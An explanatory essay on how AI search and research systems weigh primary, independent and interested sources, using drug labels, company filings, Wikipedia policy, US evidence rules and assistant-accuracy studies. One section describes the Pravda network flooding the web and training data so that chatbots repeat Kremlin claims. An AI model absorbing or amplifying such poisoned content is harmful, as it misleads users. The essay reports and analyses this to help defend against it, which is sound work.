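# When the Most Authoritative Source Is an Interested Party: How AI Systems Should Rank Sources

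## How AI systems rank sources, and why authority and interest often coincide

Source ranking, or a source hierarchy, is a rule or learned tendency by which an AI system ranks some kinds of source above others. It matters most in systems that search for documents before they answer (a step called retrieval), then read them and write a summary with citations. On most subjects, the web has far more pages than a system can read, and the pages disagree, so the system needs a way to weigh them. Developers often favour primary and official documents, such as company filings, regulators' pages, technical standards, and scientific papers rather than articles about them.

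Suppose a patient asks an AI system whether a new drug is safe. The most informative document usually comes from the company that sells the drug. The company ran the trials, holds the individual patient records and drafted the label, the official text for doctors that lists the known side effects and how often they occurred. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has to approve the label, but it works mostly from data the company submits. Newspapers and patient forums have far less detail. The company also makes more money if patients and doctors believe the drug is safe.

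Authority and interest often coincide because whoever did something has the records of it, and whoever has the power to set a price, a rule or a definition usually has business that depends on it. An AI system told to find the origin of a fact will therefore often end up with a source that has a stake in that fact.

### Four properties of a source

A *primary source* is the document that first records a fact, decision or result, such as a filing, a law, a trial report or a standard. An *independent source* has no stake in the matter, and nobody with a stake controls it. An *interested party* is a person or organization that gains or loses by what others believe about the matter. People use *authoritative* more loosely, both for a source with the power to settle a question, as a court settles what its own ruling is, and for a source with expertise or unusually good access to the facts. A drug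 maker, for example, is authoritative about its drug's safety only in the second sense.

The drug label also illustrates a *conflict of interest*, in which a source's duty to inform accurately competes with something it stands to gain. The law requires the maker to list the drug's harms, but listing them reduces sales.

Most mixtures of the four properties occur, as the sources that a system might find on the patient's question show:

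| Source | Primary | Independent | Authoritative | Interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's report of its own trial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A university team's report of a publicly funded trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A patient's forum post about her own side effects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A journal review by consultants whom the maker pays | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper story about the trial | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
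| A rival company's sales leaflet | No | No | No | Yes |

The table is simplified, since a university team also gains something from a striking result. Only independence and interest exclude each other by definition, and a source can lack both. For example, a testing laboratory paid a fixed fee may have no interest in the result, but it is not independent if its client can withhold the report.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked with these distinctions for years. Wikipedia's essay on independent sources, which explains the site's policies but is not itself a policy, gives editors three separate questions: whether a source is self-published, whether it is independent of the subject and whether it is primary. One of its examples is the Form 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies must file by law. Executives who lie on the form can go to prison, but the essay still classes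 it as non-independent because the company is making a statement about itself. The threat of prison is a reason to trust the form's figures, but the company still has a stake in them.

If a newspaper story the next morning quotes the chief executive on the same revenue of $75 billion, the essay counts the story as independent because the newspaper made its own decision to trust the executive and print the figure. That is a fair use of the word, but an AI system could easily give this independence too much weight. The story adds an editor's judgment but no new evidence about revenue, so a system that fetched both documents would have two sources whose figure came from the same place.

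An independent source can still be one-sided or wrong. A scholar who strongly favours teaching every child to read is independent on the subject if she gains nothing personally from it. A 1950 book that calls asbestos insulation safe is wrong even if its publisher had no tie to the asbestos industry.

### Where a ranking enters an AI system

A preference for one kind of source can get into a system at four points, and only one of them is a written rule.

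AI systems can pick up a bias toward a maker's account of its product from their training data. A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. If most of the text about a product is the maker's description and copies of it, the model will probably start with the same slant, even if no one intended it. That slant can matter even when the system goes on to search. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists, among the inputs ChatGPT uses to pick products, the answers the model generates before it considers any new search results. Sometimes the system doesn't search at all. A system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything) for Anthropic's Claude 4 leaked in May 2025. PPC Land (2025) reported that it included an instruction never to search for stable, well-known facts, which left the training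 data as the only source for those questions.

The search index also affects which sources a model relies on, since the model can weigh only what retrieval returns. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that researchers Chris Green and Suganthan Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT's citations changed when its searches moved between internal retrieval pipelines. Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and captured 9,946 completed searches. One pipeline, labeled "Labrador" internally, was the main feed in 88.1% of cases. Users cannot see which pipeline produced the citations.

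Developers can also filter sources at this stage. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that checks each publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets. The system discards publishers that fall short on factual reporting or political bias, then takes the full text of the top-ranked source that remains. A filter for political bias can still let through sources with a commercial stake. In shopping, sellers can send OpenAI a feed of their own product data directly, and OpenAI already has the data for merchants on the sales platform Shopify.

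A model also learns preferences in later training, from demonstrations or from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 mini trained this way to "read trusted sites" and "cite reliable sources", but doesn't define either phrase. The model now tends to favour whatever the scoring rule rewarded, and nobody can read that preference directly as they could a written instruction.

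Benchmarks show more clearly what such scoring can involve, because their makers publish the rules. Two of them disagree on whether a company's website should rank above the news. For *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web-research tasks, 30 paid annotators recorded themselves finding the answers without AI tools. Their handbook ranks the websites of directly related companies and brands first, followed by government and international bodies, Wikipedia, niche databases and, in fifth place, news reports. *DREAM* (2026), a method for grading research agents, uses a language model to score each website an agent cites on a scale of 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and general commercial sites 4 to 6.

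Part of the difference comes from the questions. VeriWeb's tasks require names, dates and figures. One task is to find which Hong Kong-listed bank's net interest margin improved most, along with its stock code and chairman's name. Checking a bank's own site for these is quick and usually gives the right answer. But an agent that learned from the recordings would learn the order in which sources were searched as well as the answers, and could use that order for questions it doesn't suit.

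DREAM's procedure has a different weakness. It reduces every citation to the root domain, so it scores the website regardless of who wrote the document. American companies file their annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them on its site. A company's account of itself would get a government agency's score there, while the same text on the company's site would probably get a commercial one.

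*Verified Misguidance* (2026) makes finer distinctions, scoring each kind of source separately for each subject. Standards bodies get the top score of 5 for engineering specifications. Official software documentation gets 4, individual coding blogs get 2, and community wikis and forums get 4 for everyday advice. The documentation loses a point because it may lag behind how programmers actually work. The stated reason does not include the publisher's possible interest in promoting the software.

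### What developers write in their instructions

Written instructions are the easiest of the four to inspect, at least where developers publish them. *REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for building search agents, includes a very common type of system prompt. The agent must put primary sources and authoritative references first, and prefer "reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation, and high-quality journalism". It must also cross-check, and note conflicts "when sources disagree". This doesn't cover cases where a company's statement about itself is the only one on the web, because there is no conflict to note.

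A sample prompt in OpenAI's guide to its deep research API, which lets programmers use its research agent, lists pharmaceutical earnings reports among reliable sources, alongside peer-reviewed research and regulators. An earnings report is a natural place to find out how much of a drug a company sold, but one of the last places a patient should look to learn whether the drug is safe, because the company writes it for investors and has a strong incentive to reassure them. A list of good sources that is the same for every question cannot distinguish between these uses.

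The preference is more explicit in the open research agent from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes how a model condenses the user's request into a research brief, a supervising agent divides the brief among sub-agents, and a last step writes the report. The guidance on sources is in the prompt for the brief, so it can affect every later step. A post on the Chinese developer site Juejin, *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*, reproduces the wording. For products and travel, the brief should favour official brand sites, manufacturers' pages or large shops such as Amazon (for user reviews) over aggregators and "SEO-heavy blogs", which are blogs tuned to rank high in search engines. For scientific questions, it should favour the original paper over surveys. For people, it should try their LinkedIn profile or personal website,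 where they describe themselves.

The product rule has a sensible motive. Many aggregators and review blogs depend on commissions and copy from one another, so the alternative to the manufacturer's page is often another interested party that knows less. But LangChain's prompt for the final report includes instructions for balanced analysis and linked citations, and none for telling the reader when a source was selling the product under discussion.

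Some instructions turn the preference into a quota. One set of research instructions, which an independent developer offers through the listing site BrowserAct, requires at least 30% of the sources in a standard report to be labeled "official". The label covers government reports, company filings and official blogs, so an agent short of its quota could meet it with three posts from a company's marketing department. A separate cap limits any single source to 25%, but it doesn't prevent an agent from relying on several documents written to serve the same interest.

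The Claude prompt leaked in 2025 reserved single searches for simple, current questions that "a single authoritative source" could answer. One search is enough for the weather, but it is risky when a question looks simple and the authoritative source has something to sell.

Readers can check few of these rules. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for Claude, but the software developer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that it omits the guidelines on web search and citation. He learned of the additional layers of instructions by asking Claude, so the evidence for what they contain is the model's own description. OpenAI does give users some control over sources in ChatGPT's deep research tool, where they can restrict a search to chosen websites or prioritize some sites, according to OpenAI's Academy site. Who should write the default rules is a separate dispute, as is how closely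 models follow them, since models have measurable preferences of their own.

### Three kinds of claim

These instructions rank documents. A single document, though, can contain claims that deserve quite different treatment.

A drug company's annual report might include this sentence: "Adjusted earnings, which exclude the cost of lawsuits, rose 12% as more doctors prescribed our treatment for a disease that affects one adult in ten."

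The company's definition of "adjusted earnings" is a *claim true by issue*, meaning one that the document itself makes true. When the company writes that the term excludes lawsuits, it settles what the term means in its report. The wording of a law and a list price work the same way. No outside source could correct the company's definition, and the company's motive does not make it less true. The motive may still explain why the company chose that definition, and a reader who takes "earnings" in the everyday sense will overestimate how well the company did.

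The 12% rise and the growth in prescriptions are *self-describing claims*, which an organization makes about its own conduct, product or results. A statement that the drug is safe would be another. These claims can be false, and the company has both access to the best records for checking them and a strong interest in presenting them well. Most of the difficulty in ranking sources comes from claims like these.

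The claim that one adult in ten has the disease is about the wider world. The company may have researched the number carefully, but it has no special access to it, and epidemiologists with nothing to sell can count patients too. The company has therefore lost most of its advantage in knowledge, but it still has a stake in the number, because a larger one suggests a larger market.

The same division applies to the shopping rules. OpenAI warns that its shopping tool can get prices wrong and sends users to the merchant's site for the most accurate details. This is right for prices, because the merchant's listing sets the price on offer. One of OpenAI's example requests is for "the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment". A maker's noise figure for its own vacuum is a self-describing claim, and whether that vacuum is the quietest also depends on every rival's vacuum. Preferring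 manufacturers' pages therefore serves the buyer well on price, less well on the noise figure, and worst on which vacuum is quietest. OpenAI's assurance that its product results are not ads and are not influenced by its partnerships is also a self-describing claim.

A source can make a claim true by announcing it only if the claim is about something the source has the power to decide. A drug maker sets the list price of its drug, but what hospitals pay after discounts depends on the actual transactions. Similarly, a legislature decides the text of a law, but writing the law doesn't determine what it will achieve.

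### Who has a stake, and what to do about it

Issuers, the companies and governments that sell shares or bonds to investors, raise money more cheaply when investors think well of them, but they face penalties for misleading those investors. They therefore have reason both to flatter themselves and to be careful. Companies in general want to make sales and avoid lawsuits. Standards bodies write definitions that can decide which products qualify for a market, and their committees often include employees of the firms that make those products. Regulators have no product to sell, but they need a budget and political support, and an agency that approved a drug will look bad if the drug proves harmful.

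Whether a public body has a stake therefore depends on the subject as well as on the body itself. Wikipedia's essay lists a government agency as a potentially independent source on a business, and a mayor's website as a non-independent source on the mayor's own city. A ranking that gives every government page the same high score does not reflect that difference.

There are three main views of how an AI system should rank sources. The first is that it should start with the primary document, because later accounts depend on that document and can add errors. The second is that it should prefer independent accounts, because an organization with a stake in the matter chooses what to record and how to describe it. The third is that no kind of source should always come first, and the system should weigh each claim by what the speaker gains from it, which psychologists call motivational vigilance.

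## The case for going to the primary document first

People who want AI systems to start with the primary document tend to be those whose job is to catch mistakes. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments and the official Law Reports. *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed* (Weiss, 2026), in the magazine *Computers in Libraries*, includes a sample prompt that tells an AI tool to "prioritize official statistics, regulator reports, and peer-reviewed papers" and to treat Reddit and Wikipedia only as leads. Journalists at Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, complained after marking a batch of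 AI answers that the assistants "do not use primary sources". LangChain's research prompt applies much the same preference to shopping and science.

Supporters of going to the primary document first give four reasons. Retelling adds errors, and the issuer often knows things that nobody else knows. People who lie in official documents also risk punishment. Finally, a named, dated document is harder to fake, or to obscure with competing content, than an ordinary web page.

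### Errors in retelling

In 2025 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called the new American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets wrote that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT later quoted Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", probably because of those reports. Each change was small, but the result was a quotation he never spoke, as a transcript would have shown.

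*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions, all of which had come from audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. For example, the assistant cited a page that did not contain the claim, or gave no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant had them in more than 24%. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or their attribution.

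Some of the mistakes were about the law, which the original text would have settled. Gemini told the BBC that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when it actually banned their sale and supply. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. The Czech case is harder for a system that looks for the primary document, because there is no surrogacy statute to find. Weiss warns that research tools are weak at proving absence, and that "I found no evidence" may only mean that the tool searched the wrong database.

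The study supports the argument about retelling less directly than its headline numbers suggest. It did not compare answers drawn from primary documents with answers drawn from news reports, and the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. The assistants also made several errors when they had the original source. Gemini cited a White House page for its claim that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Fetching the original removes the earlier retellings, but the AI's answer is itself a retelling.

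The broadcasters are an interested party here too. They want regulators to look at how prominently assistants display their journalism, and they designed and marked the test themselves. That is a reason for caution about the percentages, which depend on what a journalist considers "significant". It is much less reason to doubt the errors that anyone can check, such as an assistant naming Pope Francis as the current pope a month after his death. The percentages are also out of date. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and developers have since replaced the models.

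### What the issuer knows, and what it risks by lying

A drug company's own accountants can count its sales better than anyone outside the company can. American courts accept routine business records as evidence partly for this reason. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2021) list the usual grounds for trusting such records: staff check them systematically, regular practice produces habits of precision, the business relies on them, and the person who makes the entry has a duty to get it right.

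The notes also describe a limit to this trust. A police officer who writes down a bystander's account is acting under a duty, but the bystander isn't, so an accurate record of the account can still be wrong about what happened. A New York court excluded such a report from evidence in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930). Similarly, when a company's annual report repeats a consultant's estimate of how many people have a disease, the report is the primary source for what the company told investors, but not for how common the disease is.

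An issuer that knows the facts can still lie about them, so defenders of the primary document also point to the law. The standard example is American securities law, which requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to certify its annual report and makes it a crime to certify one they know to be false. Investors can also sue over a false statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, or over an omission that makes the rest of the document misleading. Someone who posts anonymously on a forum runs no comparable risk. Courts rely on the same idea when they accept foreign business records in civil cases without a witness. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* require someone to certify those records in a form that would make lying a criminal offense in the country of signing.

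The threat of a penalty gives readers more reason to believe a filing when liars are more likely to be caught. Penalties also don't cover every sentence in a filing. American courts generally dismiss claims over vague praise such as "industry-leading", which lawyers call puffery, and a 1995 statute shields many forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings. The threat of penalties is therefore a better reason to trust the revenue figure in an annual report than the vague praise around it.

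### Two rules of evidence

In U.S. federal courts, the best evidence rule (Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence) normally requires a party who wants to prove the contents of a writing, recording or photograph to produce the original.

The nickname "best evidence rule" overstates the rule's scope, and the drafters themselves called it misleading. The rule covers proof of what a document says, not whether it is true. It doesn't require documents to prove events, either. A man can testify that he paid a bill even if he has a receipt at home, and he needs the receipt only to prove its wording. An AI system that has to explain how a company defines "adjusted earnings" is in the same position as a lawyer proving what a document says. But the rule gives a system that has to judge whether a drug is safe no reason to prefer the maker's label.

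Courts apply the rule with some tolerance. A photocopy will usually do. If the original is lost, and the party offering the evidence did not lose or destroy it in bad faith, any other evidence of its contents is acceptable. The drafters declined to rank these substitutes because they thought a full hierarchy would create "unwarranted complexities", and that each side would present its most convincing evidence anyway because the other side could answer it. They made an exception for public records, where a certified or compared copy comes before other substitutes. A related rule lets a party summarize documents too bulky for the court to examine, provided that the other parties can inspect the originals. A working link in an AI answer likewise lets the reader inspect the original.

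The public records exception to the hearsay rule goes further, because it lets courts use a record as evidence that its contents are true. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 803(8) admits a public office's record of its own activities and of matters its staff observed under a legal duty to report. In civil cases, it also admits the findings of an official investigation. The drafters assumed that public officials generally do their duty and are unlikely to remember the details without the record.

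The exception still allows a judge to exclude the record if the opposing party shows that its source, or the circumstances in which officials made it, indicate a lack of trustworthiness. A court therefore starts by trusting the official document, and whoever doubts it has to give a reason. For official investigations, the drafters suggested considering how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to slant the result.

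The drafters cited *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) on the question of motive. After a collision at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement about the accident and died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered the statement as a business record. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the railway had prepared it for litigation rather than for running trains. A lower court had called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Yet the drafters did not want to exclude every self-serving record, and they quoted a dissenting judge's worry that hardly a grocer's account book would survive such a test. It is probably better to ask why someone wrote the document. A company keeps a ledger to run its business but issues a press release after an accident to persuade people, and a search engine is much more likely to return the press release.

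*Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988, reproduced on FindLaw) shows how far the presumption of trust can extend. A Navy training plane crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing both pilots. Their spouses sued the companies that made and serviced it, blaming a loss of engine power. The defence relied on a Navy officer's report that named pilot error as the most probable cause. The Navy was investigating an accident involving its own aircraft and crew, but the trial judge found the report trustworthy enough to admit. The Supreme Court agreed that a jury could hear the report's conclusions as well as its factual findings. Judges could still exclude any part they found untrustworthy, and the Court called the other side's right to present contrary evidence the "ultimate safeguard".

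### Forgery and flooding

A propaganda network can publish a false story on hundreds of websites, and a system that treats repetition as confirmation will accept it as true. Publishing many copies of a forged statute won't mislead a system that looks for the official text at a known address. A forger would have to break into the issuer's site or trick the system into treating another site as the issuer's.

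The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network produces no original content and spreads material from Russian state media and similar sources. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation and so has some stake in how serious the problem looks.

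In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the network. They criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

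Which prompts produced the links matters more for source ranking than how many links there were. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that copied very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from prompts about the three claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly in data voids, meaning subjects on which good sources have published little. The number of prompts was small, but the explanation is plausible. A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Ridl summarizes, is consistent with it, since questions about NATO or peace talks drew far more links to pro-Kremlin outlets than questions about Ukrainian refugees.

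Later evidence is mixed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally retested NewsGuard's prompts and found no Pravda links. But DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, along with signs that models had absorbed them. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that Gemini and other mainstream chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

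None of these tests compared a system that prefers primary documents with one that doesn't, but they suggest that such a preference would help where an official document exists. It would do little in a data void, where there may be nothing official to find, and it can't remove what a model learned in training. A larger problem is that the Russian government is an official source too. A preference for official documents would screen out the network's copies, but could then lead the system to the state bodies whose claims the network repeats.

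A document's official appearance doesn't prove that it is genuine. The U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) includes a possible new rule on deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries made with AI. If an opponent raised enough doubt about an item, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. AI systems can partly check authenticity themselves by fetching a document from the issuer's own site. Lawyers can also compare hash values, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If two files have the same code, they are almost certainly identical. Neither check shows whether the contents are true.

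### How the arguments fare on each kind of claim

In its sentence from the previous section, the drug company defined "adjusted earnings", reported a 12% rise in them, and stated that one adult in ten has a certain disease. The four arguments for consulting the company's report first are much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Argument | The definition (true by issue) | The 12% rise (self-describing) | One adult in ten (wider world) |
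|---|---|---|---|
| Retelling adds errors | Strong | Strong for what the company reported | Weak: the report is often a retelling itself |
| The issuer knows more | Strong: the issuer decides | Strong | Weak |
| Lying is punishable | Hardly needed | Strong for definite figures | Weak: the number is an estimate |
| Harder to fake | Strong | Proves only who made the claim | Proves only who made the claim |

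Some official documents are excellent evidence about the wider world. Courts have long accepted the Weather Bureau's rainfall records. The bureau had a duty to measure the rain, the instruments to do it, and no obvious interest in the result.

A single answer can mix facts that an organization has the authority to settle with judgments that it doesn't. When Radio-Canada asked where the 2026 World Cup would be played, Copilot relied only on pages from FIFA, football's governing body. FIFA chooses the hosts, so no source is better for that question. But Copilot also promised a "historic event for global football", a judgment outside FIFA's authority. Gemini did something similar when Germany's Deutsche Welle asked what the chip maker Nvidia is famous for. Half of Gemini's sources were Nvidia's own pages, and it called the company's graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers". The journalist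 who assessed the answer thought it read like a press release.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the primary document can answer that these assistants found the right pages but read them badly. Reading a document doesn't require believing it, and even a sceptic has to read a company's definition of earnings to see that it excludes lawsuits. Documents written by interested parties also contain admissions. Under the evidence rules, a statement gets special weight if it is so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. A drug label's list of harms is somewhat like such a statement.

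The reply is sound about documents, but it relies heavily on the reader. A court can risk admitting an interested party's record because the opposing lawyer will attack it, but even that safeguard can fail. In the *Rainey* trial, the defence questioned a dead pilot's husband about two damaging passages from a long letter he had written, and the judge stopped the husband's lawyer from bringing out the rest. The quotations were real, but the Supreme Court held that they had given the jury a distorted picture of the letter.

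An AI system usually answers one person, with no opponent present, so it would have to raise the opposing arguments itself. Weiss suggests doing this with a second prompt that asks for arguments against the first answer. Weiss would also check business claims against official registers, trade sources and direct evidence, as well as company filings.

A system that reads a document carefully still cannot recover what the issuer left out. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who evaluated the answer objected that these sites omit the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office so long. A system that read only those pages, however sceptically, would not learn about the changes. It would have to know of them already or consult a source the Russian government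 did not control.

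## The case for preferring independent accounts

An outside historian's account of Putin's presidency would almost certainly mention the two constitutional changes that the Kremlin's pages omit. People who want AI systems to prefer independent accounts worry more about such omissions than about false statements in official documents. An interested party can mislead readers without stating anything false, because it decides what to measure, which results to publish and what to call them.

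Probability gives another reason to prefer independent accounts. Suppose two newspapers each do their own reporting and get a certain kind of fact wrong one time in five. Both will be wrong only about one time in 25, and even then they may make different mistakes, so their agreement is good evidence. A company's press release, website and annual report can't support one another in this way, because the company had the same motive when it produced all three.

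Wikipedia and medicine have the best-developed versions of this view. Their rules are written for people who must summarise more research than they can check themselves, and AI systems are in roughly the same position.

### Wikipedia's rules

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, articles should rest mainly on secondary sources, which analyse or interpret primary ones. Editors may use a primary source only for "straightforward, descriptive statements of facts" that any educated person could verify by reading it. For example, they can take a track listing from a record label or a plot from the novel itself, but they need a secondary source, such as a critic, for an interpretation of the novel.

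Under the policy, a primary source is generally "the best source for its own contents", which supports part of the case for primary documents. The policy goes no further because primary sources are easy to misuse. One of its examples combines the United Nations' stated aim of keeping the peace with the fact that the world has had 160 wars since its creation, which implies that the UN has failed. If an editor writes "only 160 wars", the sentence implies that the UN has succeeded. An AI system that summarises several primary documents makes combinations like this all the time, and readers can rarely tell which conclusions came from the system.

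A secondary source can still have a stake in its subject, so Wikipedia's verifiability policy separately tells editors to use independent sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". It classes press releases, company websites and election manifestos as self-published because nobody without a conflict of interest has checked them.

A company can still be a source about itself, but the material must be "neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim", because a company has most reason to distort facts that affect its image. The material can't include claims about third parties, such as rivals, or about events unrelated to the company, where the company has no special knowledge. There must be no reasonable doubt that the material is authentic. The article as a whole also can't be based mainly on such material. Otherwise, it could consist of acceptable sentences on subjects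 that the company had chosen.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules are stricter for medicine. Its guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* tells editors to rely on reviews of the research and generally to avoid single studies, because many single results don't hold up. Scientists at the drug company Bayer reported in 2011 that they could replicate only about 20 to 25% of the prominent studies they examined, and scientists at Amgen reported in 2012 that they had replicated 6 of 53. Wiki Education's *Why these sourcing requirements* adds that nobody marks the studies that other scientists have since disproved or ignored, so a lay editor can't recognise them without the help of a review.

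Under the guideline, editors also word a claim according to the strength of its source. When a large trial found in 2010 that vitamin E and selenium did not prevent prostate cancer, editors could report this as the finding of one study. Once reviews agreed, editors could state it as fact. The type of source needed also depends on the claim. In the guideline's invented example, Dr Foster's Magic Purple Pills, editors need strong medical sources for the claim that the pills cure everything, but an ordinary source is enough for their colour and shape.

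### Reviews above trials

Evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in the best available research, has a similar ranking. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies that meet stated criteria, assess their quality and often combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. For the question of whether a treatment helps, *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at level 1, a single randomised trial at level 2, and reasoning from how the body works at level 5. A reviewer has to consider all the trials that meet the criteria, even if a drug maker advertises only the one that favours its product.

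For the question of how common a disease is, however, the Oxford table ranks a current random survey or census of the local population first and a review of surveys second. Someone checking the drug company's "one adult in ten" should therefore look for a good local survey, which is a primary source.

The table also ranks studies by design, not independence, and has no column for who funded them. Wikipedia's guideline tells editors not to reject a high-quality review because they object to its funding. This stops editors from dismissing any result they dislike, but industry-funded studies do tend to report favourable results, so ranking by design alone can miss a real problem.

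A review also can't be better than the studies in it. *New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of five randomised trials of strict blood-sugar control in hospital patients. Most of the trials had inadequate blinding, and the combined result was compatible with both substantial benefit and substantial harm. By contrast, doctors are quite certain that hip replacement helps patients with disabling arthritis, although nobody has tested it in a randomised trial. Murad and colleagues would take reviews off the top of the ranking and use them as a lens for examining the studies.

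### A company that calls itself carbon neutral

Suppose a parcel company announces in its annual sustainability report that it has been carbon neutral since 2024. The report explains that the company counts emissions from its own vans and depots, but not from its contractors' lorries. It covers the emissions it does count with carbon credits, which are certificates for emissions that other projects, such as new forests, have avoided or absorbed. No outsider has written about this. Wikipedia's rules would divide the report roughly as follows.

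| In the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Carbon neutral" covers vans and depots, not contractors | State as fact about the report | The report is the best source for its own definition |
| The company bought credits for 40,000 tonnes | Attribute to the company | Only the company has vouched for the figure |
| It has been carbon neutral since 2024 | Attribute with the definition, or leave out | The claim is self-serving |
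| It is the greenest carrier in the country | Leave out | The claim is self-serving and also concerns rivals |

Editors could disagree about the third row. Wikipedia's essay on independent sources allows statements from an organization with a stake if the text names the organization, as in "Organization X said 10,000 people showed up to protest". Wikipedia's page on avoiding self-descriptions is stricter, and doesn't give a subject's description of itself "an iota more weight" than anyone else's. If editors include the claim, it needs the definition beside it, because a reader who learns only that the company "says it is carbon neutral" will probably assume that the claim covers the lorries.

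A newspaper investigation of the forests behind the credits would give editors something firmer to cite than the announcement or a story that merely repeated it.

An AI system has less room than an encyclopaedia to leave things out. Wikipedia can omit the company's emissions without readers noticing. But if a customer asks an AI system whether the company is carbon neutral, the system has to report the company's claim, explain what it covers and say that it found no independent check.

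### When independent accounts copy the interested party

The argument from probability fails if the second newspaper copies the first. Both are then wrong one time in five, and ten more copies don't improve the odds.

The Signpost (2008), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, listed press releases from respected universities among the sources that Wikipedia accepted. But universities compete for attention and prestige. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested how far university press releases could be trusted. They collected 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories about the same research.

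The researchers compared releases and news stories with the journal papers and looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, turning a correlation into a cause (so that "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" became "drinking wine increases cancer risk"), and applying results from animals or cells to people. Each kind appeared in 33% to 40% of the relevant releases, and news stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release had.

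Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated in each case.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
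| Animals or cells to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and animal studies held up well, but the result for advice did not, perhaps because of how exaggerated advice was measured. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to overindulge, the warning counted as exaggerated advice.

Several of the same researchers worked on both British studies, so a separate Dutch study, which Bratton and colleagues summarise, is valuable. It covered 129 university releases and 185 news articles from 2015, and again found a strong link between exaggeration in the releases and exaggeration in the articles. The British studies found no clear sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, but Dutch newspapers were about 1.5 times as likely to pick them up.

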